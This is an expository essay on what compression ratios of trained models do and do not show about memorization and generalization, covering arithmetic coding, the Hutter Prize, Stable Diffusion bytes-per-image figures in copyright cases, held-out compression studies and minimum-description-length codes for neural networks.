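# What compression ratios do and do not show about memorization and generalization in models

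## The inference from compression to abstraction

A compression ratio is the original size of some data divided by its size after compression. A photograph that takes 25 megabytes as raw pixels and 3 megabytes as a JPEG has a ratio of about 8. Machine-learning researchers, and lately lawyers, apply the same idea to trained models. Such a model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program predicts its training data well. The weights usually take up far less space than the data. In a copyright case about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, an expert put the training dataset at around 220 terabytes and the weights at 3.44 gigabytes. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary on the legal blog TechnoLlama, quotes these figures, which give a ratio of about 64,000.

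From numbers like these many people draw a conclusion about what the model has learned. The inference has four steps:

1. The model is far too small to hold its training data.
2. So training must have kept the patterns that many examples share and dropped the particulars of each one.
3. Patterns that cover so much data in so little space are abstractions, so the model has learned rules and concepts and is not looking up stored answers.
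4. Abstractions apply beyond the cases they came from, so the model's concepts, and any goals it has acquired, will carry over to new situations.

Each step has some support. No method can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so a large reduction in size means that the data had regularities and the method used them. A rule that accounts for billions of examples in a few gigabytes is unlikely to do so by luck. If the rule isn't tied to any particular example, there is no obvious reason for it to fail on the next one. Step 4 also matters in practice, because a developer who trains a model on examples of good conduct wants it to behave well in situations the examples don't cover.

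### Why a better predictor is a better compressor

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three bits are enough to pick out one of eight equally likely symbols, since each answer halves the options. In general, a symbol to which a predictor gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, which is one bit at probability 1/2, three bits at 1/8, and about ten at 1/1000. A 1,000-letter text therefore takes 3,000 bits if the predictor gives each actual next letter a probability of 1/8, and 1,000 bits if it gives each a probability of 1/2.

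Arithmetic coding turns such predictions into a file. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurred, divides that part according to the predictions for the next symbol, and repeats this until the last symbol. Then it writes down, in binary, a number inside the final interval. Likely symbols leave a wider interval, so a shorter number is enough to identify it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) encode the string AIXI as an example in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The letter A has probability 0.45 and leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45, the letter I narrows this to 0.09–0.36, and the finished code is seven binary digits long. The decoder runs a copy of the same model, which makes the same predictions, and uses them to recover the letters from the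 number.

Training a language model minimizes this same quantity, the number of bits per symbol, so it also trains a compressor. Conversely, any compressor can serve as a generative model if one treats the continuation that lengthens the compressed file least as the most probable. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, to generate text, images and audio this way. They also found that large language models trained mainly on text compressed images and speech better than the specialized formats PNG and FLAC, not counting the size of the model. This is some of the better evidence for step 3, because memorized web pages would be little help in compressing images.

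The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered the Hutter Prize for better text compression since 2006. To win it, according to the prize's page *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, an entrant must compress a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia further than the last winner and recover it exactly. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll compressed it to about 110.8 megabytes in September 2024, a ratio of 9.03. Hutter argues that a compressor has to find regularities, and that the deeper regularities in an encyclopedia are matters of meaning. The prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates this with a passage on markup languages from which Hutter removed twelve words. A reader who knows no English can fill a few gaps by matching strings, someone who knows English can fill more, and an expert on the subject can guess nearly all of them. The compressed file needs little or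 no space for a word that can be guessed correctly.

Hutter attaches conditions that the four-step inference leaves out. To penalize memorization, his contest counts the decompressor's size in the total, since otherwise an entrant could hide the text inside the program. He also warns that a huge network trained on the whole internet may do well on test data because it has effectively stored them. The ratio of 64,000 for Stable Diffusion differs from the contest's ratios because nobody recovers the 220 terabytes from the weights.

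### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hutter gives the example of the first thousand decimals of π, which look random to someone who doesn't recognize them. Recognizing them makes it possible both to replace the list with a short program and to predict the next digit.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. The second program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, so the first program can't exist. In practice, a compressor gives only an upper limit on a file's complexity, and a file that looks incompressible may follow a simple rule that no one has found.

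Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the idea in a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, to explain why learning from raw data works at all. He argued that a good compressor given two files, X and Y, together should do no worse than it would on each separately, and that whatever it saves by joining them is structure the files share. If X is a large body of raw text and Y is the task one cares about, compressing X well will help with Y to the extent that the two have something in common. The shortest program would exploit all of the shared structure. That program can't be found in practice, but Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network amounts to searching the small programs it can implement, and that bigger networks come closer to the ideal.

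This is probably the most ambitious case for step 3, though Sutskever acknowledged that it still involves a lot of hand-waving. It offers less support for step 4. If X and Y share nothing, compressing X does not help with Y, and Sutskever noted that the classical guarantees for learning from labeled examples require the training and test data to come from the same distribution. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview published by Patel, he says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorized every technique, and who will probably have a worse career than a talented classmate who practiced for 100. This is compatible with his case for compression, because a model can extract a great deal of structure from an enormous dataset and still transfer it poorly.

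### Lossless and lossy compression

Hutter's contest and Sutskever's theory both concern lossless compression, which recovers the original exactly, as with a zip file. Lossy compression, as in JPEG images and MP3 audio, saves more space but recovers only an approximation. A language model combined with an arithmetic coder compresses any text losslessly, but its weights alone are at best a lossy record of the training text. The four-step inference tends to conflate the two kinds of compression, because steps 1 and 2 treat the weights as a lossy record, while much of the theory behind step 3 is about lossless codes. Hutter denies that the two are interchangeable, writing that lossless compression implies AI "but lossy compression doesn't".

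Defenders of image generators rely on the idea that models compress their training data lossily. In April 2023, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organization, argued that Stable Diffusion holds four gigabytes of information about more than five billion images, which is less than one byte per image, so it cannot contain copies of them all. The arithmetic is right, and EFF was careful to set aside whether the model contains copies of *any* of them. People who repeat the argument are often less careful. Some images could take up far more space than the average. A tenth of those four gigabytes could hold 4,000 complete pictures of 100 kilobytes each without changing the average.

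The size argument has since appeared in a court judgment. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store the copyright works used in training. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* summarizes the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features, which is step 2 almost word for word. But the ruling is weak evidence on the technical question because the experts' evidence on it was uncontested. As TechnoLlama points out, both sides accepted that models can memorize some works, and Getty did not assert that the weights contained any particular one of its own.

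The best recent full statement of the inference by a researcher is Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies a 2026 conference paper. Conklin argues that a language model lacks the space to store everything verbatim, so it has to discard some of it. In Conklin's account, a lossless format behaves like a lookup table, whereas a lossy one is "forced to abstract". Losing idiosyncratic detail brings inputs that play the same role in prediction close together inside the model, so a new prompt lands near old ones for which the model already has sensible outputs. Conklin concludes that more compression means more robust generalization, as long as the information needed for prediction is kept. This argument covers everything in the four steps except goals.

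*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this inference. It reports that training brings language models close to the theoretical optimum for discarding information about the input while keeping what predicts the next piece of text, and that how close a model comes predicts its scores on a wide range of benchmarks. But the paper measures information in a model's internal representations, not a ratio of file sizes, and a high ratio doesn't establish that a model is near that optimum.

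One of Conklin's examples, MP3, also suggests how step 4 might fail. MP3 works because its designers knew what people can hear, so an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only information in the recording. Which details are disposable depends on what the compressor is for, and the discarded details may be the ones needed in a new situation.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had earlier used the comparison with lossy compression to urge caution. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. The copier saved space by storing a single copy of image patches that looked alike. The three rooms on one floor plan measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copier printed 14.13 in all of them. This seems to me a fairly direct answer to the claim that a compressor is "forced to abstract". Discarding detail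 does force it to treat different things alike, but nothing ensures that they belong together. Chiang sees chatbots' fabricated facts as errors of the same sort, readable but wrong. He adds that paraphrasing makes a program look like a student who has understood the material, when it may only have lost the exact words.

Chiang therefore disputes step 3 but accepts steps 1 and 2. He even writes that someone looking for an exact sequence in such a model won't find it. That claim is too strong, because researchers have extracted verbatim passages from language models.

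### Memorizing and generalizing at once

A learner can both memorize and generalize, though both sides of this dispute tend to treat evidence for one as evidence against the other. A pupil who knows the times table can recite 7 × 8 = 56 from memory and also work out 23 × 47 = 1,081 by long multiplication, and neither success is evidence that she lacks the other ability.

Here, memorization means information in a model about particular training examples, beyond what knowledge of the general pattern would supply. Generalization means good performance on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Researchers call data from a different source or situation "out of distribution." An abstraction is a compact rule or variable that a model uses across many cases, including cases unlike those in its training data.

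A model can generalize to new cases without learning the abstract rule behind them. Chiang reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, though most of those sums appear nowhere on the web. With five-digit numbers its accuracy fell to ten per cent, apparently because it did not carry the 1. Later models no longer fail this way, but GPT-3's arithmetic remains a clear example of an ability between recalling stored answers and applying a rule.

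Neural networks can also memorize, as the pupil does. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on entirely random labels. The networks memorized the labels, although networks of the same kind generalize well when the labels are real. Memorizing some examples may even help a model keep an accurate general rule. Penguins differ from other birds in many ways, so a model that changed its general idea of a bird to fit them would do worse on other birds than one that memorized penguins as an exception. Memorization can also cause mistakes. When researchers alter a famous brainteaser to make it easy, models often give the memorized answer to the original. The essay suggests that such mistakes may be limited to problems that resemble famous ones, and that the general rule may still work on others.

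Even an ideal compressor would memorize. Chiang notes that the best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic problems would probably be to derive the rules and write a calculator. If the file also included a random ten-digit phone number, the shortest program that prints the file would have to contain that number, which takes about 33 bits, because no rule produces it. Even a file of sums of two random five-digit numbers has a compression ratio of only a little over 4. Each sum takes about 18 characters of text, or 144 bits. The rule for adding supplies the answer, but the program must still store the two numbers, which takes about 33 bits. A file that repeats one sentence a million times can have a ratio in the hundreds of thousands, even though the program that prints it contains that sentence word for word.

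## Finding out which ratio is being quoted

People call both Stable Diffusion's 64,000 and the Hutter Prize's 9.03 compression ratios, but the two numbers measure different things. At least four other quantities share the name. One way to sort them is to ask how a lookup table would score, where a lookup table is a program that stores exact copies of examples and has no rule for anything else. If a lookup table can reach a high ratio of some kind, a high ratio of that kind is not evidence that a model has learned abstractions.

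| Name | Formula | Could a lookup table score well? |
|---|---|---|
| File-size ratio | size of the training set ÷ size of the model file | Yes, by storing a few examples and dropping the rest |
| Data-only ratio | size of the data ÷ code length | Yes, on data it has stored |
| Total ratio | size of the data ÷ (code length + size of the model) | No, because the table itself counts |
| Held-out ratio | size of held-out data ÷ their code length | No, because it has no entries for new data |
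| Weight ratio | size of the weights ÷ their size after pruning or quantization | Yes, if it used more space than its entries need |
| Prompt ratio | length of a training string ÷ length of the shortest prompt that elicits it | Yes, because a short key can retrieve a long entry |

The code length is the sum of −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the symbols x₁ to xₙ, which is the number of bits arithmetic coding needs when the model supplies the probabilities. A lookup table that holds the text gives every next symbol a probability of 1, so the code length is 0 bits and the data-only ratio has no upper limit. Its total ratio is about 1, because the table is as long as the text. On held-out data, the table can only give every possible next symbol the same probability, so its ratio is again about 1 unless the held-out data repeat some of the training data.

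The weight ratio measures how much the model can be compressed, not the data. Pruning removes weights that make little difference, and quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A high ratio doesn't rule out memorization, since a lookup table that used 32 bits for every letter would shrink fourfold at 8 bits a letter without losing an entry. A low ratio is just as hard to interpret. Delétang and colleagues ran gzip and a stronger compressor, LZMA2, on the 16-bit weights of a network with 38 million weights and got ratios of only 1.08 and 1.12, but a network with random starting weights, which has learned nothing, would also barely compress. The weight ratio matters mainly because some theorems use it to bound a model's errors on new data.

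A high prompt ratio is a sign of memorization. Suppose a prompt of 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) makes a model output a 200-token passage from its training data. The ratio is 20, and since the prompt is too short to contain the passage, most of the passage probably came from the weights. The exception is a passage that follows from a rule, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which a model could produce from a short prompt without having stored it.

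### Bytes per image in Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's 2022 announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a single file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes" and recommends version 1.4 of the weights. CompVis, the research group that developed the model, lists that version at 4.27 gigabytes on its download page, *stable-diffusion-v-1-4-original*. Training began on laion2B-en, the English-language part of a collection of captioned web images. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) puts this part at 2.3 billion images. The file therefore has 1.9 bytes, or about 15 bits, per image.

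This figure depends first on numerical precision. The 4.27 gigabytes use 32 bits per weight, but CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* tells users with limited memory to load the weights at 16 bits. That leaves 0.93 bytes per image, close to the often-quoted "one byte per image". Rounding the weights this way doubles the file-size ratio without the model learning anything more general. The download page also offers a 7.7-gigabyte file with two sets of weights for the same network. Counting that file instead of the 4.27-gigabyte one would nearly halve the ratio.

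The ratio also depends on the resolution used to calculate the size of the training images. A raw image takes three bytes per pixel, so it takes 197 kilobytes at 256 × 256 pixels and 786 kilobytes at 512 × 512. CompVis trained at the smaller size first and then at the larger one. Counting the images at the larger size quadruples the ratio, but often adds no information, because enlarging a small picture only adds bytes. By Beaumont's count, only 488 million of the 2.3 billion images exceed 512 pixels in both height and width.

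The main network never receives pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, first reduces each 256 × 256 image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Stored at two bytes each, those 4,096 numbers take up 24 times less space than the original image. This step is lossy, works much like JPEG, and can shrink new images as well as old ones. Counting only the data that reaches the main network lowers the file-size ratio to about 4,400.

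Duplicates inflate the ratio too, because a second copy of a picture adds to the size of the training set but gives the model almost nothing new to store. Beaumont explains that the dataset's makers removed duplicates by web address, so the same picture at two addresses stayed in. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) searched for images with nearly the same numerical description. They found roughly 700 million duplicates, about a third of the dataset, and estimated that 91% of the images they flagged were duplicates. Duplicates also make memorization more likely, so the file-size ratio and the amount of memorization can rise together. CompVis did no further deduplication and observed "some degree of memorization" of duplicated images.

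Even the number of images is uncertain. The first stage of training ran for 237,000 steps of 2,048 images, so it used at most 485 million images, about a fifth of laion2B-en. Later stages used smaller selections. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the training set as 160 million images, probably because it counts only a later stage. The table shows the results of these choices for the same model.

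| What one counts | Bytes per image | File-size ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion images at 256 × 256, 32-bit weights | 1.9 | 106,000 |
| The same images, 16-bit weights | 0.93 | 212,000 |
| 2.3 billion images at 512 × 512, 32-bit weights | 1.9 | 424,000 |
| 1.6 billion images at 256 × 256 without duplicates, 32-bit weights | 2.7 | 74,000 |
| 2.3 billion images as the autoencoder's output, 32-bit weights | 1.9 | 4,400 |
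| 160 million images at 512 × 512, 32-bit weights | 27 | 29,000 |

The highest ratio is almost a hundred times the lowest. The expert's ratio of 64,000 in the Getty case falls between them, probably because 220 terabytes is the size of the images as compressed files, not raw pixels.

In every row the file is too small for a lossless copy of every training image, as EFF argued, but nothing else about what it stores follows from its size. A 4.27-gigabyte folder of 42,700 photographs from the dataset, at 100 kilobytes each, would have the same file-size ratio as Stable Diffusion and contain only stored images. A file of that size could also hold blurred versions of many more images, or general patterns plus a few thousand exact copies. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine what the model can produce.

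Lawyers have used this kind of number to argue opposite things. EFF cited the small file in defense of image generators. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, Judge William Orrick noted a claim by Stability AI's chief executive in an American case that artists brought against the company. The chief executive had said that the finished two-gigabyte file could "recreate" every image in a 100,000-gigabyte collection. That ratio of 50,000 counted in the artists' favor, and Orrick let their copyright claims proceed. If "recreate" means an exact copy, the chief executive's claim can be true of only some of the images.

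### One gigabyte of Wikipedia, with and without the weights

Delétang and colleagues measured both the data-only ratio and the total ratio on one gigabyte of English Wikipedia, the same file the Hutter Prize uses. They split the text into 2,048-byte pieces and had each language model predict every piece separately. For the total ratio, they counted two bytes for each weight. They report the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so a lower percentage means a higher ratio.

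Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, compresses the gigabyte to 8.3% of its size, a data-only ratio of 12.0. Counting the weights raises the figure to 14,008.3%, a total ratio of about 0.007, because they add 140 gigabytes to the 83 megabytes of compressed data. For a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 800,000 weights, counting them raises the figure only from 21.7% to 21.9%, because they take up 1.6 megabytes.

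| Compressor | Data-only ratio | Total ratio |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| LZMA2 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Transformer, 800,000 weights | 4.61 | 4.57 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 11.2 | 0.071 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 12.0 | 0.0071 |

Chinchilla's compression ratio of 12.0 leaves out the size of the decompressor, while the Hutter Prize record of 9.03 includes it, so the two can't be compared directly. Under the prize's rule, Chinchilla would have turned one gigabyte of data into 140 gigabytes.

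The total ratio also depends on how much data there is. If Chinchilla kept shrinking similar text to 8.3% of its size, it would need about 150 gigabytes of text before the compressed text and the weights together were smaller than the original, and about a terabyte before its total ratio was better than the 800,000-weight transformer's. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes and found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save. A poor total ratio on one gigabyte is therefore weak evidence that Chinchilla has learned nothing general. It would be fairer to count the weights against all the text they help to compress, or to use a prequential code, which transmits each example using a model trained only on the earlier ones and so never sends the weights.

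The data-only figure has a different weakness. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of the 12.0 may come from recalling the articles and some from predicting them, and the ratio does not separate the two. The small transformers have a milder version of the same problem, because Delétang and colleagues trained them on the first tenth of the test file.

### Data the model has not seen

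Text written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this to measure held-out ratios for 14 language models. They collected news, Wikipedia articles, code and scientific papers from each month between 2017 and 2023, and compared how well each model compressed text from before and after its training cutoff.

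The clearest result comes from two series of Meta models. Most of LLaMA's training text dates from 2020 or earlier, while Llama 2's runs to September 2022. The two compressed stories from the BBC's front page about equally well until the start of 2020. Then LLaMA got worse, while Llama 2 held steady until its own cutoff and got much worse after that. Llama 2 compressed the news of 2021 as well as earlier news, so the 2021 stories were evidently no harder to compress. LLaMA did worse on them because it had not trained on text from that period.

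The table converts the BBC results into ratios. The last column gives the increase in code length per byte of text.

| Compressor | Ratio, 2017–2022 | Ratio, 2023 | Extra bits in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.74 | 2.68 | 2% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 12.3 | 11.7 | 5% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 12.7 | 12.0 | 6% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 13.8 | 12.5 | 10% |

Most of the compression remains on new text. A ratio of 12.5 on news from three years after the cutoff is far above gzip's 2.7, and stored articles can't account for it. This is good evidence for step 2 of the inference, that the models have learned a great deal about English and how news stories go. But the largest model also loses the most compression, and about 40% of its advantage over the smallest one disappears on text from 2023. It seems to have both generalized better and memorized more.

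The loss probably overstates memorization, though. A model whose training text ends in 2020 could not have learned the name of a prime minister who took office in 2022, so new stories are harder for it to compress even if it never memorized an old one. How much this matters depends on the kind of text. The models compressed scientific papers from 2023 as well as earlier ones, or slightly better, perhaps because academic style changes slowly. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, needed 16% more bits for code from 2023 than for earlier code, even though gzip compressed the 2023 code about 10% better.

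The Wikipedia results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues followed the same 500 articles from month to month, and much of an article's 2023 version may be old text. The results still give some idea of how much recall can raise a ratio. Gzip compresses the Wikipedia articles and the news stories about equally well. The smallest LLaMA does only slightly better on Wikipedia than on news, but the largest reaches a ratio of about 27 on Wikipedia over the whole period, compared with 14 on news. Wikipedia was part of LLaMA's training data, so the largest model had probably stored a good deal of these articles. Its code length rises by 31% on the 2023 versions according to the paper's table, though the text gives 20%. Chinchilla shows no such jump with size (the version with 7 billion weights shrinks Wikipedia to 10.2%, and the largest to 8.3%), so recall may have contributed less to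 its ratio of 12.0.

Images are a harder test for a language model than new text. Delétang and colleagues report impressive results, but give two sets of figures. In the abstract, Chinchilla 70B compresses image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. In the results table, the figures are 48.0% and 21.0%. Both sets beat PNG's 58.5% and FLAC's 30.3%, so the conclusion is the same, but anyone quoting a ratio should say which set it comes from. The small transformers, trained only on Wikipedia, made the images larger. The one with 800,000 weights expanded them to 185% of their original size, so a good ratio on one kind of data did not carry over to another.

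The results for Llama 2 7B conflict more seriously. Delétang and colleagues found that it compressed image patches to 53.4% of their original size. When Li and colleagues gave the same model grayscale image patches from BBC news pages, the output was 182% of the original size. PNG did about as well in both studies, so the images don't explain the difference. The input format might, since Li and colleagues fed in each byte as a token that is reserved for raw bytes and seldom appears in ordinary text. If so, the model's ability to compress images depends heavily on how they are presented, and is weaker evidence for general abstractions than the first results suggested.

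### Compression and benchmark scores

Models that compress held-out text better also tend to do better on other tasks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public language models on up to 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Each model compressed web pages, Python code and mathematics papers from between June and October 2023, the newest text available, using the same amount of context. Models that needed fewer bits per character had higher average benchmark scores, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect straight line). Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95.

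The compressed text has to match the subject of the benchmark. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. They also left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. These models appeared to have trained on material from two of the benchmarks, possibly including test questions, and they scored higher than their compression predicted. This supports using compression of fresh text to measure ability, because memorizing a benchmark's answers raises the score without helping the model predict new papers.

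The correlation is still poor evidence that compression produces abstractions. TriviaQA, which largely tests factual recall, has one of the strongest correlations with compression, at −0.951. Larger models trained on more data tend to store more and predict better, so compression will correlate with tests of either ability. Huang and colleagues also studied only base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. Much of current models' skill in mathematics and coding comes from that later training, so the linear relationship may not hold for them.

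*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a higher ratio is always better. It reports 0.55 bits per byte for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for the largest Llama 3.1, which are data-only ratios of 14.5 and 14.8. The test text came from the Pile, a public collection from 2020 that either model may have trained on. Every text has some unpredictability, called its entropy, that general knowledge can't remove. A model that encodes its training text in fewer bits than the text's entropy is relying on details of that particular text, which don't help with other text.

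Badger and Neligeorge prove a version of this claim. They also report that small language models generalized better when training brought their loss close to the estimated entropy of the text but not below it. A higher data-only ratio on training data is therefore an improvement only up to a point, past which the model generalizes worse. Nobody yet knows where that point is for a large model, because estimating the entropy of language accurately still takes too much computation.

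## Counting the model as well as the data

A lookup table gets a perfect data-only ratio because that ratio leaves out the size of the table. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, instead selects the model with the shortest total description, which is the bits needed for the model plus the bits needed for the data once the receiver has the model. It is hard to decide how many bits a neural network needs, because there are several ways to send one and their totals can differ by a factor of more than a thousand on the same task.

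*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares these methods using two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Both have the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only Alice has the labels, which give the digit in each image, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the whole set takes about 199,000 bits. A network that recognizes digits would shorten the message, but Bob doesn't have the network either.

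### Three ways to send a network

In a two-part code, Alice trains a network, sends its weights, and then sends the labels by arithmetic coding with the network's predictions. The total is

L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, L(θ) is the number of bits it takes to send them, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label yᵢ of image xᵢ.

By this count, neural networks seem to be very poor compressors. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 160 times as many as the labels take without any model. Blier and Ollivier list a network with 98.4% accuracy on new digits whose weights take more than 8.6 million bits. Pruning and quantization reduce that to 400,000 bits at best, still twice as many as the labels alone. But any particular code gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. Other researchers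 found that a network can reach 90% accuracy when training adjusts it along only 290 random directions. Those 290 numbers take 9,280 bits, though Alice would still have to send corrections for the labels that the network predicts badly.

The variational code saves bits by specifying weights less precisely, since most don't need all 32 bits. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed it for neural networks in 1993. Alice finds a probability distribution β over weights that work about equally well. She and Bob have agreed beforehand on a broader distribution α, called the prior. The total code length is KL(β‖α), which measures in bits how far β narrows down α, plus the average code length of the labels under weights drawn from β.

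Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 1,024 values of a weight, and any of 64 of them would work equally well. Naming a value takes 10 bits, but Alice can use 6 bits of some other message to choose among the 64. Once Bob has the labels, he can repeat her calculation, find the same 64 values, and recover those 6 bits from the one she chose. Sending the weight therefore takes only 4 bits on net. This is why people also call it the "bits-back" code.

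The prequential code avoids sending weights altogether:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on the training procedure, including the random numbers it uses.
2. Alice sends the first few labels at 3.32 bits each.
3. Both train their networks on those labels, so the two copies remain identical.
4. Alice encodes the next batch of labels with her network's predictions, and Bob decodes them with his.
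5. Both train on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat steps 4 and 5 until Bob has every label.

At the end, Bob can train on the full set and obtain the same final network as Alice. The total code length is −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where each probability comes from the network before it trained on that label, so every label is held-out data when Alice encodes it. A network that only memorizes earlier labels does not shorten the code for the next one.

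Blier and Ollivier used this method to send the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, with an eight-layer network that reached 99.5% accuracy on test images. The table also gives their results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color photographs for training, in ten classes. They report the inverse of the ratio used here, so their 0.02 for MNIST becomes 49.

| Code | MNIST: bits | Ratio | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10: bits | Ratio | Test accuracy |
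|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 1 | 10% | 166,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8.6 million | under 0.03 | 98.4% | over 428 million | under 0.0004 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400,000 | under 0.5 | 98.4% | over 14 million | under 0.02 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 9.0 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 1.9 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 49 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 3.7 | 93.3% |

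The variational figures come from the paper's table. Its text instead gives 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR-10. With either set of figures, the variational code for MNIST is more than five times as long as the prequential code, which is odd because variational training directly minimizes its own code length. Blier and Ollivier leave the cause open. The simple distributions they used for β may fit the weights badly, or the optimization may have fallen short. Someone with only the variational results might conclude that accurate networks compress badly, because the variational code favored small networks with mediocre accuracy.

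Even 4,100 bits is only an upper limit. The prequential code wastes bits early on, when the network has seen little data and may do worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the best network was using fewer bits per label than random guessing (3.32) after about 1,000 images, but its running total took 5,000 images to catch up. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, found a procedure that needs less computation, training one network continuously while replaying earlier examples, and report much shorter codes for several image datasets. The length of a prequential code therefore depends partly on how well the network was trained.

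The total also leaves out the training software. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) points out that a complete count would include the architecture, the optimizer and every other choice, and that the length of the source code and its libraries gives an upper limit on the bits needed to describe them. This hardly affects a comparison between methods that differ by a few lines of code, but it is a serious omission for MNIST taken alone, because 4,100 bits is only about 500 bytes and the training program would be longer than that. The usual defense is that the program is general and contains none of the labels, which is mostly fair, although researchers have spent decades choosing architectures that work on MNIST.

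### Networks that fit random labels

Image classifiers can memorize random labels, which shows why the model has to be counted. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It got 100% of the training labels right and 9.78% of the test labels, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network and training procedure also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. Fitting the random labels took only modestly longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

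The first network must contain the CIFAR-10 labels, since anyone with the images and the weights can recover them. Random labels from ten classes for 50,000 images take about 166,000 bits, only a tenth of a bit per weight.

Blier and Ollivier prove that no method can compress random labels appreciably. The chance that any code saves more than 21 bits on a random set is less than one in a million, because there are too few short programs. They also say that networks which fit random labels contain no information and have learned nothing. This is true of the network they trained variationally, whose weights stayed at the prior, but not of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, which had stored nearly all the labels. The proof implies only that Alice can't get the labels into Bob's network by sending fewer bits than it takes to send the labels themselves.

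The control also rules out a common explanation of why networks generalize, that they can represent only simple rules. A learner limited to simple rules would have failed to fit the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though its model class is not simple. Because the same network can memorize or generalize, its size and flexibility don't show which it has done. To find out, one has to measure what the network has taken from the data it was trained on.

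### Regret and excess description length

Two recent measures do this by subtracting something from the prequential code length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the code length of the same training labels under the final network. The result is the prequential regret, the number of bits Alice would have saved if Bob had started with the final network. Yang and colleagues use the regret to bound a network's errors on new data without a test set.

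Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract what the final network would need for equally many unseen labels. This gives the excess description length, or EDL. With n training examples, and with losses in bits per example,

regret = prequential code length − n × training loss

EDL = prequential code length − n × test loss

where both losses are those of the final network.

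MNIST shows how regret and EDL differ. Suppose its 60,000 training labels are random and the final network fits them all. While Alice is sending the labels, each takes at least 3.32 bits on average, so the prequential code takes about 199,000 bits. The final network needs almost no bits to encode the same labels, so the regret is also about 199,000 bits. If the network gives every digit a probability of 10% on new images, 60,000 new labels also take about 199,000 bits, so the EDL is zero.

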